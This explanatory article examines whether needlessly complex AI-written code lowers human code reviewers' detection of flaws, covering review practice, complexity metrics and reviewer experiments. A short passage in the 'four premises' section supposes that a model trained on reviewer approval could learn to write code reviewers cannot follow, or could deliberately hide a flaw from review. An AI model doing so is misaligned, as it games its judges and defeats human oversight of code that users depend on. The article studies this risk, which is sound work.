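# Unnecessary complexity in AI-written code and what human reviewers miss

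## How code review works and why complexity might weaken it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program, usually before it is merged into the main codebase. Code review became a formal discipline in 1976, when Fagan published a method of code inspection at IBM with assigned roles and meetings. Today's process is less formal. One or two colleagues read the change in a web browser, comment on the lines that concern them, and approve it once they are satisfied. Google, which has published an account of its practice, requires review for almost every change, however small.

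AI systems now write a good deal of the code submitted for review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, write that developers are spending more time reviewing code than writing it. Review is useful only if the reviewer can understand the code, and reviewers might be less likely to catch a flaw in code that is longer or more intricate than its task requires.

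### From submission to approval

Suppose an online shop applies a discount twice. Someone records the problem as an issue. A developer or an AI agent changes the code in a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main code after review. The pull request has a title, a description and, if its author was careful, a link to the issue. In many projects, automated checks then build the program and run its tests, and a person reviews the change only after those checks pass. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 333,001 pull requests on the hosting site GitHub, in which 34% of the descriptions were empty.

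The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the old version of the changed lines on the left, the new version on the right, and a little unchanged code around them. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli modelled the review screen in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* on the tools that companies use. It showed at most four unchanged lines above and below each change until the reader expanded the view. In everyday work the reviewer can open the rest of the program, but has to find the relevant part, along with the issue, the documentation and the test reports.

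*Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) observed ten developers at a multinational software company as they thought aloud through 34 reviews. The developers first tried to establish what the change was for and why it was needed. They then went through the code piece by piece, trying to understand and assess each part and choosing whether to comment, look for more information, run the code or vote. The paper compares this to how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. A commander recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and takes the first action that seems likely to work, without listing every option. If the comparison holds, reviewers stop reading when the change seems good enough rather than trying to prove the code correct.

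According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes, or comment without doing either. At Google, an engineer who marks a change "looks good to me" vouches that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google considers the second more important. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to check whether the description makes sense, whether all the changes belong in one pull request, and whether the pieces interact sensibly. It also includes a separate pass for complexity. Reviewers at both companies can therefore object to code because it is hard to follow, but Google tells its reviewers to defer to the author's approach unless an alternative would make the code easier to understand or work better.

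If the reviewer requests changes, the author revises the code and sends it back for another review. This can happen many times. When the reviewer approves the discount fix, it becomes part of the main code and the shop's customers start to depend on it.

### What reading adds to testing

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. It can be repeated on every change with little effort, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A reader can think about an input that nobody tried, notice that the change solves the wrong problem, or see that the next person will struggle to work on the code. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) call problems that make code hard to work on later evolvability defects, and point out that methods which rely on running the code cannot detect them.

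Most changes made during review address these problems. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made to code under review in two projects. About 75% concerned maintainability and 25% what the program does.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with human judgement of AI-written code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that had passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged years before. They rejected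 some pull requests for poor quality, such as verbose code, and others because they judged that the change broke other code or did not fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind current models, and no model had a chance to revise its work after feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to AI code today. The study still shows that maintainers can reject a large share of the code that passes tests.

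### Terms for what reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of a change's flaws that the reviewer finds. Research papers often call it review effectiveness. It is hard to measure on ordinary code because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains. Experimenters therefore put known flaws, called seeded defects, into code and count how many of them reviewers find.

A delocalized defect is a flaw that a reviewer can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The smallest change in the experiment by Baum and colleagues contained three flaws, one of them delocalized. The other two were wrong boundary checks, which a reader could spot by looking at the lines that contained them. The delocalized defect was a call that passed two values in the wrong order, and to notice it a reader had to compare the call with a definition elsewhere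 in the change.

Reviewers can also err by judging faulty code correct (a false approval) or by reporting a flaw that is not there (a false alarm). Papers use "false positive" for both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studies people judging language models' answers and programs, the false positive rate measures how often they accept wrong work. In studies of review comments, a false positive is usually a groundless complaint. Depending on the paper's definition, a low false positive rate may therefore mean that a reviewer rarely approves bad changes or that the reviewer rarely complains without cause.

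### How much ordinary review misses

Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that 54% of code reviews at Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. The figure comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), in which Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied changes committed to Mozilla's main repository during 2013. After cleaning the data, they had 28,127 reviews and classed 15,188 of them as having missed a bug.

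Nobody reread the code to find those bugs. Kononenko and colleagues used a method called SZZ, after the initials of the three researchers who introduced it in 2005, which works backwards from repairs:

1. Take a later change that fixes a reported bug, and list the lines that it removed or altered.
2. Use the version history to find the earlier change that last touched each of those lines.
3. Discard any earlier change that developers made after the bug report, since it cannot have caused the bug.
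4. Treat the remaining earlier changes as the source of the bug, and count the reviews that approved them as misses.

They also searched the six months after 2013 for repairs, so that a bug from late in the year had time to surface.

This procedure can blame code that did not cause a bug. Mozilla's tracking system did not separate bug reports from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues treated every change as a bug fix. If a developer rewrote a sound line to add a feature, the earlier change could therefore look faulty. When they checked the links for 100 changes by hand, 39 of 429 (9%) were wrong because they led only to formatting, comments or blank lines. The true error rate is probably higher. Yang and colleagues, who used SZZ on other projects, called it noisy and had an AI model judge whether the blamed lines had introduced the bug, which left 736 of 1,168 links.

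Errors also occur in the other direction. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points to cases where SZZ finds nothing because the fix and the original mistake are in different files. The Mozilla count also leaves out bugs that nobody had reported by mid-2014. The 54% is best read as a rough figure, and earlier work with Mozilla data produced 42% and 30%.

The 54% is also the share of reviews that missed at least one bug, not the share of bugs missed. A review that caught nine bugs out of ten counts as a miss, as does one that caught none, so the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewers stopped. It supports the more modest claim that, at a project with a strict review policy, approved changes often still contained a bug. These changes were not unusually large. The median was 34 lines, and Kononenko and colleagues had excluded the largest 5% from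 their analysis.

Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, found that developers and managers at Microsoft gave finding defects as the main reason for review, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Kamalı and colleagues cite a later Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

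### Overload and obscurity

Kononenko and colleagues found that Mozilla reviewers with longer queues of waiting requests were more likely to miss bugs, and that larger changes were more likely to pass review with a bug in them. Their statistical models explained only 12 to 17% of the variation, and larger changes contain more bugs to miss. Still, the results suggest that complexity might weaken review by making changes larger and reviewers' queues longer.

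Reviewers are overloaded when they receive more code than they can read carefully in the time they have. Similarly, a teacher with 120 essays to mark by morning only glances at the last thirty, even though no single essay is hard to read.

Code is obscure when a flaw in it is hard to see even if the reviewer has time. A lease is obscure in the same way if the rent depends on a term that page nine defines by reference to an appendix. A tenant with a whole afternoon to read it can still sign without realizing what the rent will be.

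A reviewer with too much code to read needs a smaller workload or more time, while a reviewer who can't follow the code needs simpler code or help from someone who knows where to look. A change can cause either problem without the other. Renaming one thing in two hundred files makes a long but simple change, while ten dense lines can confuse even a patient expert. Often, though, the two problems occur together, because a longer change takes more time to read and also puts more distance between the parts a reviewer must connect to find a delocalized defect. Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity in their experiment because the two usually rise together. That is reasonable, but it means that a poor result on a large, complex change does not by itself show which one caused it.

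### The argument in four premises

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of AI-written code becomes a formality. A language model can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with subtle errors, and the human approves it because it looks right, the tests pass, and careful review would take too much effort. This is a position paper with no new data, and it concludes that AI agents should take over most reviewing. Yang and colleagues, who tested such agents on known bugs from open-source projects, recommend keeping humans involved. In mid-2026 the best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the code was merged, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

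A different response is to keep the human reader and change what arrives on the screen. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. AI-written code contains unnecessary complexity, meaning size or intricacy beyond that of a simpler known version that meets the same requirements.
2. Complexity lowers the detection rate, through overload, obscurity or both.
3. Reviewers do not make up the loss.
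4. People can measure the complexity and limit it before the code reaches a reviewer.

If all four are true, limits on complexity should help reviewers catch a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code.

Each premise needs its own evidence. The second must hold for complexity that could be removed. Some tasks are intricate, and evidence that reviewers do badly on hard problems would not show that they do badly on bloated solutions to easy ones. The third covers anything a reviewer might do in response to difficult code, such as reading more slowly, running it, asking for a simpler version or refusing to approve it. The fourth requires a measure that tracks what makes code hard to review, and a limit that reduces the difficulty instead of moving it to another place the reviewer must still read.

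None of the premises depends on why the code is complex, which could be mere clumsiness. The further claim that training or intent could favour code that is hard to review needs separate support. Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever human judges approve its code, and the judges approve faulty code more often when they cannot follow it. The model could then drift towards code that people cannot follow, without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raises a similar hypothesis about training on human feedback, that an imperfect reward leads a model to exploit its judges' weaknesses. A model, or a person using one, might also deliberately choose code that reviewers read badly in order to get a flaw past review.

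## What counts as unnecessary complexity, and how it is measured

To judge code unnecessarily complex, a reviewer has to compare it with a simpler known version that meets the same requirements. A reviewer who sees only a 400-line change may suspect bloat but needs at least a sketch of a shorter version to show it. The simpler version has to be known because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, and it would be unfair to fault an author for missing a solution that nobody has found.

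Requirements include more than the right output. An online shop may need its checkout code to respond within half a second, reject malformed orders and come with tests. Many arguments about whether code is too complicated are really about which of these things somebody asked for.

### Essential and accidental complexity

The idea goes back to *No Silver Bullet* (1986), in which Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. Essential difficulties are inherent in what the software has to do. A payroll program, for example, must handle the exceptions in the tax rules however it is written. Accidental difficulties come from the way people produce software. A programmer who writes the payroll program in machine language also has to think about registers and branches, which a high-level language makes unnecessary. Brooks took the terms from Aristotle, so "accidental" here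 means "not inherent" rather than "by mistake".

Brooks doubted that much accidental difficulty was left to remove. Removing all of it would make programmers ten times as productive only if it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He also pointed out that much complexity comes from having to fit other systems' interfaces, and that redesigning the software alone cannot remove this complexity.

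This pessimism does not apply directly to bloated code. The accidental difficulties Brooks described came mostly from languages, machines and tools, which affect every programmer who uses them. Unnecessary complexity is complexity in one solution that another solution to the same task lacks, and the amount can vary between authors. Brooks also counted fitting a program within limits of speed and memory as an accidental task, but under this definition, code that makes a program fast is necessary if the program has to be fast.

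In *Structured Testing*, guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Watson and McCabe (1996) tried to measure unnecessary complexity. One of their examples is a function with three decisions, which in theory gives it four independent paths. Exactly one of the decisions is true on any run, so only three paths can occur. They rewrote the function so that the two counts matched.

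The gap is an appealing measure because it needs no second version of the code, but it has serious limits. No program can compute it for all code. It also flags a loop that always runs ten times, which may be perfectly sensible, and ignores surplus code that does run. (Watson and McCabe use "essential complexity" for something else again, the degree to which a function's control flow is tangled.)

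### Hard cases

Suppose a function calculates a delivery fee and first checks that the order total is not negative. The check is useful if the total comes straight from a web form. If the calling code has already rejected negative totals, the function meets the same requirements without the check, unless the project requires every function to validate its own inputs. In a clearer example from Watson and McCabe, a C function tests whether a counter is above zero and then tests it again on the next line. Nothing has changed the counter in between, so the second test can be removed.

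Extra tests make a pull request longer without making the program more complex. If a project requires tests, the fair comparison is with another tested version, and it makes sense to count test lines separately. A test is surplus if some other test would fail whenever it does. For example, if delivery is free on orders of 50 or more, tests at 49.99 and at exactly 50 can look repetitive, but each could catch a mistake that the other misses.

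Code made more general for future needs is the most contentious case. Support for twelve currencies is unnecessary today in a shop that sells in one, but Brooks observed that all successful software gets changed, and the author may be right about next year. The definition uses the requirements at the time of review, which include a signed contract to sell in Japan but not a hunch that the shop will expand. This penalizes authors who correctly anticipate future needs, but the reviewer has to read the extra code now and check it against requirements that nobody has written down.

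Optimised code is often longer or stranger than the plain version. The added complexity is unnecessary if the plain version is fast enough. A plain version that is too slow does not meet the same requirements, so it is not a valid comparison. Timing both versions usually shows whether the optimisation is needed.

A short line can be unnecessarily complex too. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) discusses a well-known compact function that finds the day of the week by storing month offsets as characters in a string. All five developers who rated its readability gave it 1 out of 5, but four established readability models ranked it as more readable than most of 1,100 code samples, between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. A version with the offsets in an ordinary list of twelve numbers would be longer but less intricate, and most readers would call it simpler. When the shorter version is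 also the more intricate one, someone has to judge whether size or intricacy matters more to the reader.

### The common measures

A small example helps to explain the measures. An online shop delivers free on orders of 50 or more. On smaller orders it charges 9 for express delivery and 4 for standard delivery. In the programming language Python, a plain version looks like this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
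    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    if express:
        return 9
    return 4
```

The simplest measure is lines changed, which is the number of lines a pull request inserts plus the number it deletes, so an edited line usually counts twice. Adding the fee function as new code counts as six lines changed. Watson and McCabe object that line counts depend heavily on programming language and layout, and a closing bracket on its own line counts as much as a dense formula.

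Duplication is the share of the code that repeats other code in the project. Tools search for matching runs of lines or symbols above a minimum length, and some ignore differences in names and numbers. Brooks assumed that programmers merge two similar parts into one subroutine, so a long repeated block is good evidence that a simpler version exists. The other common measures score how complex code is but don't show whether that complexity was necessary.

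Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through code. To calculate it, draw each step as a point (a node) and each possible move from one step to the next as an arrow (an edge). Then

M = E − N + 2P

where M is the cyclomatic complexity, E the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, normally one for each function. The fee function has six nodes: two tests, three return steps and a common exit. Seven edges connect them, so M = 7 − 6 + 2 × 1 = 3. A quicker way is to count the two-way decisions and add one. The result is also the number of tests that Watson and McCabe recommend for the function.

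Cyclomatic complexity treats every decision in the code alike. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, compares two functions that both score 4 on this measure. One adds up prime numbers using a loop inside another loop. The other turns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into words using a simple list of cases, and is easier to follow.

Campbell's alternative, cognitive complexity, works as follows:

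- Add one for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a condition, a loop or an error handler.
- Add one more for each level of nesting around such a break.
- Count a whole list of cases once, and count a run of identical logical operators once.
- Add nothing for splitting code into functions.

In the prime-number function, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop adds 2, the condition inside both adds 3, and a jump back to the outer loop adds 1, for a total of 7. The list of cases scores 1. The fee function scores 2 because neither of its conditions is inside the other. Campbell based the rules on programmers' intuitions about what is hard to follow, and partly on the behaviour the rules would encourage. In a shorter piece, *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell reasons that programmers will try to improve whatever score a tool shows them, so the score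 should not penalise readable code.

The maintainability index combines several measures into one number. Oman and Hagemeister proposed it in 1992, according to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024). NDepend's *Maintainability Index* explains that they wanted to help Hewlett-Packard predict how hard an unfamiliar codebase would be to maintain. They found the weights by regression, that is, by fitting formulas to data. A 1994 paper quoted by yegor256, in *Maintainability Index*, mentions about 50 candidate models. The version in Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) is

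MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)

where L is the number of lines, M the cyclomatic complexity, ln the natural logarithm and V a quantity called Halstead volume. Higher scores mean code that should be easier to maintain. The original scale ran from 171 down to negative numbers without limit, and Microsoft cut it off at zero because differences among very bad scores were no use to anyone. An older form, which Verifysoft's *Measurement of Maintainability Index (MI) with Testwell CMT++ and CMTJava* describes, adds up to 50 points for comments.

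Halstead volume is V = T log₂ D, where T is the total number of symbols in the code and D is the number of different ones. Tools differ in what they count as a symbol. If a pair of brackets counts as one symbol and commas and colons are ignored, the fee function has 17 symbols, 12 of them different. Its volume is then about 61 and its maintainability index is 70.

The weights make the index mostly a measure of length. Before rescaling, doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 11.2 points, while adding a decision lowers it by 0.23, so one doubling has the same effect as about 49 extra decisions. Shape of Code's *Halstead McCabe a complicated formula for LOC* (2025) argues that even Halstead's and McCabe's measures are little more than roundabout line counts.

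Watson and McCabe argue that size and complexity are independent, citing one function with 282 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and another with 30 lines and a complexity of 28. These examples prove that a longer function can be less complex than a shorter one, but not that this is common. Campbell accepts that for whole applications, cyclomatic complexity rises and falls with the number of lines.

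### The same fee with needless layers

The following version charges the same fee for every order:

```python
class FreeFee:
    def amount(self):
        return 0

class StandardFee:
    def amount(self):
        return 4

class ExpressFee:
    def amount(self):
        return 9

FEES = {
    (True, True): FreeFee,
    (True, False): FreeFee,
    (False, True): ExpressFee,
    (False, False): StandardFee,
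}

def choose_fee(total, express):
    return FEES[(total >= 50, express)]()

def delivery_fee(total, express):
    return choose_fee(total, express).amount()
```

To check the express fee in the plain version, a reviewer reads two neighbouring lines after the test for free delivery. Here the reviewer starts at the bottom, moves up to `choose_fee`, works out which pair of true and false values applies, finds that pair in the table, and then looks up the class it names. Nothing in the requirements calls for any of this. The measures nevertheless split evenly on which version is simpler:

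| Measure | Plain | Layered | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, without blank ones | 6 | 19 | Plain |
| Cyclomatic complexity, highest of any function | 3 | 1 | Layered |
| Cyclomatic complexity, all functions together | 3 | 5 | Plain |
| Cognitive complexity | 2 | 0 | Layered |
| Maintainability index, from function averages | 70 | 83 | Layered |
| Maintainability index, whole file | 70 | 54 | Plain |

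The layered version contains no conditions or loops because it uses a table lookup to make the choice. Each of its five functions has two nodes and one edge, and therefore a cyclomatic complexity of 1. Together they have E = 5, N = 10 and P = 5, which gives 5 − 10 + 10 = 5. Cognitive complexity is zero because Campbell's rules add nothing for functions, classes or table lookups.

Which version scores better on the maintainability index depends on whether the tool averages over functions or scores the whole file, because the average function in the layered version has only two lines, while the whole file has 19. Both uses are legitimate, because the older formula works with averages and Verifysoft's tool reports a score for each function, each file and all files together.

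Checking for duplication also does not help. A search for repeated ten-line blocks finds none in either version. The three classes are near copies of each other, but a tool would detect this only if it matched blocks as short as three lines and ignored names and numbers.

The example is contrived, but tables and small classes are ordinary programming techniques that can make a larger program easier to follow. Measuring one function at a time cannot show whether they did. Watson and McCabe warn against splitting a function just to lower its score, and suggest a test: if the only name anyone can think of for the new piece of "printwords" is "more_printwords", the split was a bad idea. They also describe a developer who divided cyclomatic complexity by the number of branches in a function's lists of cases. Under that formula, adding a ten-way branch that did nothing could lower a function's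 score from 90 to 10.

### How well the measures predict human understanding

The largest test of cognitive complexity is *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, a meta-analysis that Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner published in 2020. It uses data from ten earlier experiments in which people evaluated 427 pieces of code about 24,000 times in total. They worked out what the code would print, answered questions about it, filled in blanks or rated how easy it was to understand. The researchers averaged the results for each piece of code and correlated them with its cognitive complexity. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

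| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People spent longer on code with a higher score. The correlation was fairly strong, with the score accounting for about 29% of the variation in time between pieces of code (the square of the correlation). Some of that probably reflects length, since code with more loops and conditions also tends to have more lines.

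The result for correct answers was weak and inconsistent, though it matters more for review, where accuracy is more important than speed. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensated for harder code by spending more time on it. If so, a team can use the score to estimate how much time reviewers will need, but the experiments cannot show what happens when reviewers do not have that time. Only one of the ten experiments involved finding a bug, and it used six pieces of code and provided data only on the time taken.

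Other measures had done worse. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures, including line count, cyclomatic complexity, comment quality and the developer's own experience. They used data from 63 professional developers and 50 Java functions. Only one measure correlated with the time taken, at 0.11, and eight correlated with ratings, the strongest at −0.13. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with different statistics and found a small but significant relationship for combinations of code features.

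The gap between 0.11 and 0.54 looks larger than it should. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled many experiments and averaged across readers before calculating the 0.54, which removes differences between people and tends to raise a correlation. Their figure is a better guide to how a group will fare on average than to whether a particular reviewer will struggle with a particular function.

Whether a complexity metric is related to how well people understand code also depends on the task. A reviewer has to both trace what code does step by step and explain its purpose. Kasto and colleagues, whose study Muñoz Barón and colleagues also summarise, analysed students' answers in a programming exam. Cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting were related to how well students traced code, but not to how well they explained its purpose in plain English.

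### Readability ratings and AI-written code

Readability models try to predict how readable people will say code is. They reflect the work of review less directly than comprehension tests do, because code can read smoothly and still be hard to understand. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, checked four such models on AI-written code. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, write solutions to small programming puzzles, and kept 120 that ran and had at most 50 lines. Then 390 programmers each judged about seven randomly selected solutions.

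The programmers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.14, and even the most experienced group scored only 0.16. Sergeyuk and colleagues dropped 11 pieces of code that had no clear majority and compared the models with the majority verdict on the other 109. The best model, by Scalabrino and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.325 with that verdict. The other three had correlations between −0.04 and 0.03, no better than guessing.

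The majority called only 16 of the 109 pieces unreadable, so a few votes could change the result, and the failure is less serious than it looks. The low agreement is more worrying, because no score can match all programmers if they disagree about what is readable.

Interviews with 15 developers in the same study suggest what the standard measures leave out. The developers brought up the structure of the code 30 times, its style 15 times, its naming 14 times, its length seven times and its nesting six times. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity don't take names into account. If a programmer renamed every variable in the fee function to a meaningless letter, every score in the comparison above would stay the same.

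Wang and Barr designed a model, published in October 2026, to capture some of this. It is a weighted sum of 11 features. Four are traditional, such as the number of operators per line and the length of the longest line. Two measure whether the names and operations in the code form a few related groups or scatter across many. The other five use a language model to measure how surprising parts of the code are. If the language model gives a symbol probability p based on the code before it, the surprise is −log₂ p. A symbol with probability one half scores 1, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 scores 10. An unexpected name or an unexplained number therefore raises the score.

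Wang and Barr tested the model on 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated, drawn from six sets. They correlated the model's ranking with the human ranking within each set and averaged the six results. The average was 0.631 when they trained the model on parts of all six sets, and 0.638 when they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which they only asked for a rating, averaged 0.537. A count of logical lines averaged −0.361, so longer code had a weak tendency to get lower ratings.

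Wang and Barr's advance is smaller than their headline result suggests. They chose the 11 features using all six sets, so the sixth set was never completely new to the model. Their own set of 17 programs, on which the model did best, also counts as much in the average as a set of 360. Without it, the model's average falls to about 0.59. An older formula by Posnett and colleagues, which uses only Halstead volume, line count and the variety of symbols, averages 0.53 on the same five sets. That formula was among those that did no better than guessing on the AI-written code in Sergeyuk and colleagues' study, so formulas that do well on older samples may not do well on AI-written code.

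In a second experiment, Wang and Barr made 200 classes from well-maintained projects less readable in 13 ways, for example by removing comments or adding unused code. Their model scored 93.8% of the altered Java classes and 87.6% of the altered Python classes lower than the originals, and GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better on both. Comparing two versions of the same code is evidently easier than ranking unrelated pieces of code. It is also closer to the comparison that the definition of unnecessary complexity requires, although the alterations were cruder than most bloat that reviewers see.

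### Which measures can stand in for difficulty of review

None of these studies measured how many flaws reviewers found in a whole pull request. Most used short pieces of code that readers could see all at once, so they provide little evidence about flaws that depend on several files. Still, cognitive complexity is a usable guide to how long a function takes to understand, and lines changed is a crude guide to how much there is to read. A team that uses both should total each one over the whole change, because the layered fee function looks best when a tool measures each part separately.

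Cyclomatic complexity is better suited to planning tests. The maintainability index adds little information to a line count and can be misleadingly high for code split into small pieces. Wang and Barr's model is the best available predictor of how people will rate short pieces of code, but those ratings are opinions, and a reviewer can find code pleasant to read and still approve a mistake in it.

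These scores are more informative when they compare two solutions to the same task, because both solutions then have the same essential complexity. A lower score for one solution is still only a reason to look at the other. Someone has to read both and confirm that they meet the same requirements.

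## Experiments on whether size and complexity hide flaws from reviewers

The ideal experiment on whether complexity makes reviewers miss flaws would randomly assign each reviewer to one of two versions of a code change. Both versions would do the same job and contain the same seeded defects, but one would be plain and the other needlessly long or intricate. Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment. The closest ones either compare changes that also differ in other ways or use snippets much shorter than a real change.

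### One small change and two large ones

Baum and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 50 developers, 46 of them professionals. Each developer reviewed one small change and then two large ones in random order. All three changes came from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. The large changes already contained three flaws between them. The researchers added more, ranging from misspelled messages to a forgotten adjustment in a complex algorithm. Participants had no time limit and were asked to report only mistakes in what the code does.

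| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, all changed functions together | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Flaws | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number found | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average review time in minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |

The mean detection rate was 59% on the small change and 35% on the large ones. *Peer Review on Open Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) found that the median reviewed change had 11 to 35 changed lines, depending on the project and the type of review. In every project it covered, at least three quarters of the changes had no more than 174 changed lines. The small change was therefore of ordinary size, and the large ones were bigger than most changes those projects reviewed.

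The mean detection rate could be lower for the large changes just because their flaws happened to be harder to find. Baum and colleagues therefore also tracked one kind of flaw, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. It occurred once in the small change and twice in change A. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers found it (76%). Of the 25 who reviewed change A as their first large change, nine found the first instance (36%) and eight found the second (32%).

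Of those 25 people, nine found both the flaw in the small change and the first instance in the large change (change A), ten found only the one in the small change, six found neither, and nobody found only the one in the large change. If the two were equally easy to find, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

The small change always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the drop, but probably not much of it. The first large review followed a warm-up that averaged less than ten minutes, and the 25 people who reviewed change A last found the swapped values about as often as those who reviewed it earlier (ten and eight times, compared with nine and eight).

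The results don't clearly show whether size or complexity made reviewers miss flaws. Change A had twice as many lines as change B, and B was nearly 50% more complex than A, yet reviewers found 35% of the flaws in each. Baum and colleagues were surprised by the match. They suggest that they may have picked two changes of similar difficulty by chance, or that the detection rate may stop falling once a change is large enough. Change A also contained a lot of code that had only been moved, so its line count probably overstates how much reviewers had to understand.

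### Missed flaws per hundred

Suppose 100 small changes each contain one pair of swapped values. At a detection rate of 76%, a single reviewer misses 24 of them. In 100 changes like A, where the detection rate is 36%, the reviewer misses 64, nearly three times as many.

Many teams ask two people to review a change. If each reviewer has the same probability p of finding a flaw, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on the other's, then the probability that k reviewers all miss it is

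(1 − p)ᵏ

*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) uses an equivalent formula to explain why each additional reviewer contributes less than the one before. For two reviewers, the formula gives 0.24² ≈ 0.06 for the small change and 0.64² ≈ 0.41 for the large one.

| Flaws missed per hundred | Small change | Large change A |
|---|---|---|
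| One reviewer | 24 | 64 |
| Two reviewers, fully independent | 6 | 41 |
| Two reviewers who always miss the same flaws | 24 | 64 |

Even if we generously assume that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, three people reviewing the large change would together miss 26 of every 100 flaws, slightly more than one person reviewing the small change.

The assumption is too generous because some flaws are harder to find than others, so a flaw that one reviewer has missed is more likely to be a hard one. If 50 of 100 flaws in large changes are fairly easy, with a 62% chance of detection, and 50 are hard, with a 10% chance, one reviewer misses 19 easy flaws and 45 hard ones, or 64 in total, as before. Two reviewers both miss about 7 of the easy flaws and 40 or 41 of the hard ones, for a total of 48 rather than 41, even though neither has influenced the other.

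Real reviewers have more in common than that. They usually see the files in the same order, so their attention may fade at the same point. Colleagues may share a mistaken belief about how the program works, and each may read less carefully knowing the other is reading. The true figure for two reviewers of the large change is therefore probably between 41 and 64, unless they deliberately look for different things.

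These numbers are also imprecise. The 36% comes from 25 people and one flaw, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 55%, so one reviewer might miss anywhere from 45 to 80 of every hundred such flaws.

### Too much to hold in mind, or less effort

A reviewer may miss a flaw in a large change because it contains too much to keep in mind, or because the reviewer starts to skim. Baum and colleagues looked for signs of both.

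Forty-five participants took a test of working memory, the part of memory that holds information while a person is using it. They had to remember letters while doing simple sums. Those with better scores tended to have found more delocalized defects, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.24. For all other flaws it was −0.01. This fits the idea that a reviewer has to remember one part of the code while reading another to find a delocalized defect. Judging by the individual scores, good working memory seemed to be necessary for finding many of these defects but did not guarantee it.

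If limited memory caused the drop from 59% to 35%, people with lower memory scores should have had a larger drop. Baum and colleagues found a difference that was far from statistically significant. With so few people, this is weak evidence against the memory explanation, but the explanation still lacks direct support.

The review times suggest that effort mattered as well. Participants spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change, seven on change B and three on change A. Some of the time on the small change must have gone into getting used to the tool and the unfamiliar code, but the gap is large. On average, reviewers spent 30 minutes on their first large change and found 3.7 flaws, then spent 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. Time spent was the best predictor of how many flaws a participant found overall, with one more flaw for roughly every additional 15 minutes. Participants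 who worked one at a time in a quiet room at their own company found 43% of the flaws, compared with 36% for those who took part online.

These results don't prove that more time would have raised the detection rate, since motivated reviewers may be both slower and more careful. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were mentally overloaded despite trying hard or had decided to put in less effort than the task needed. Nobody had set a deadline, so the reviewers did not run short of time. Either the code was obscure to them or they chose to stop before they had read it carefully.

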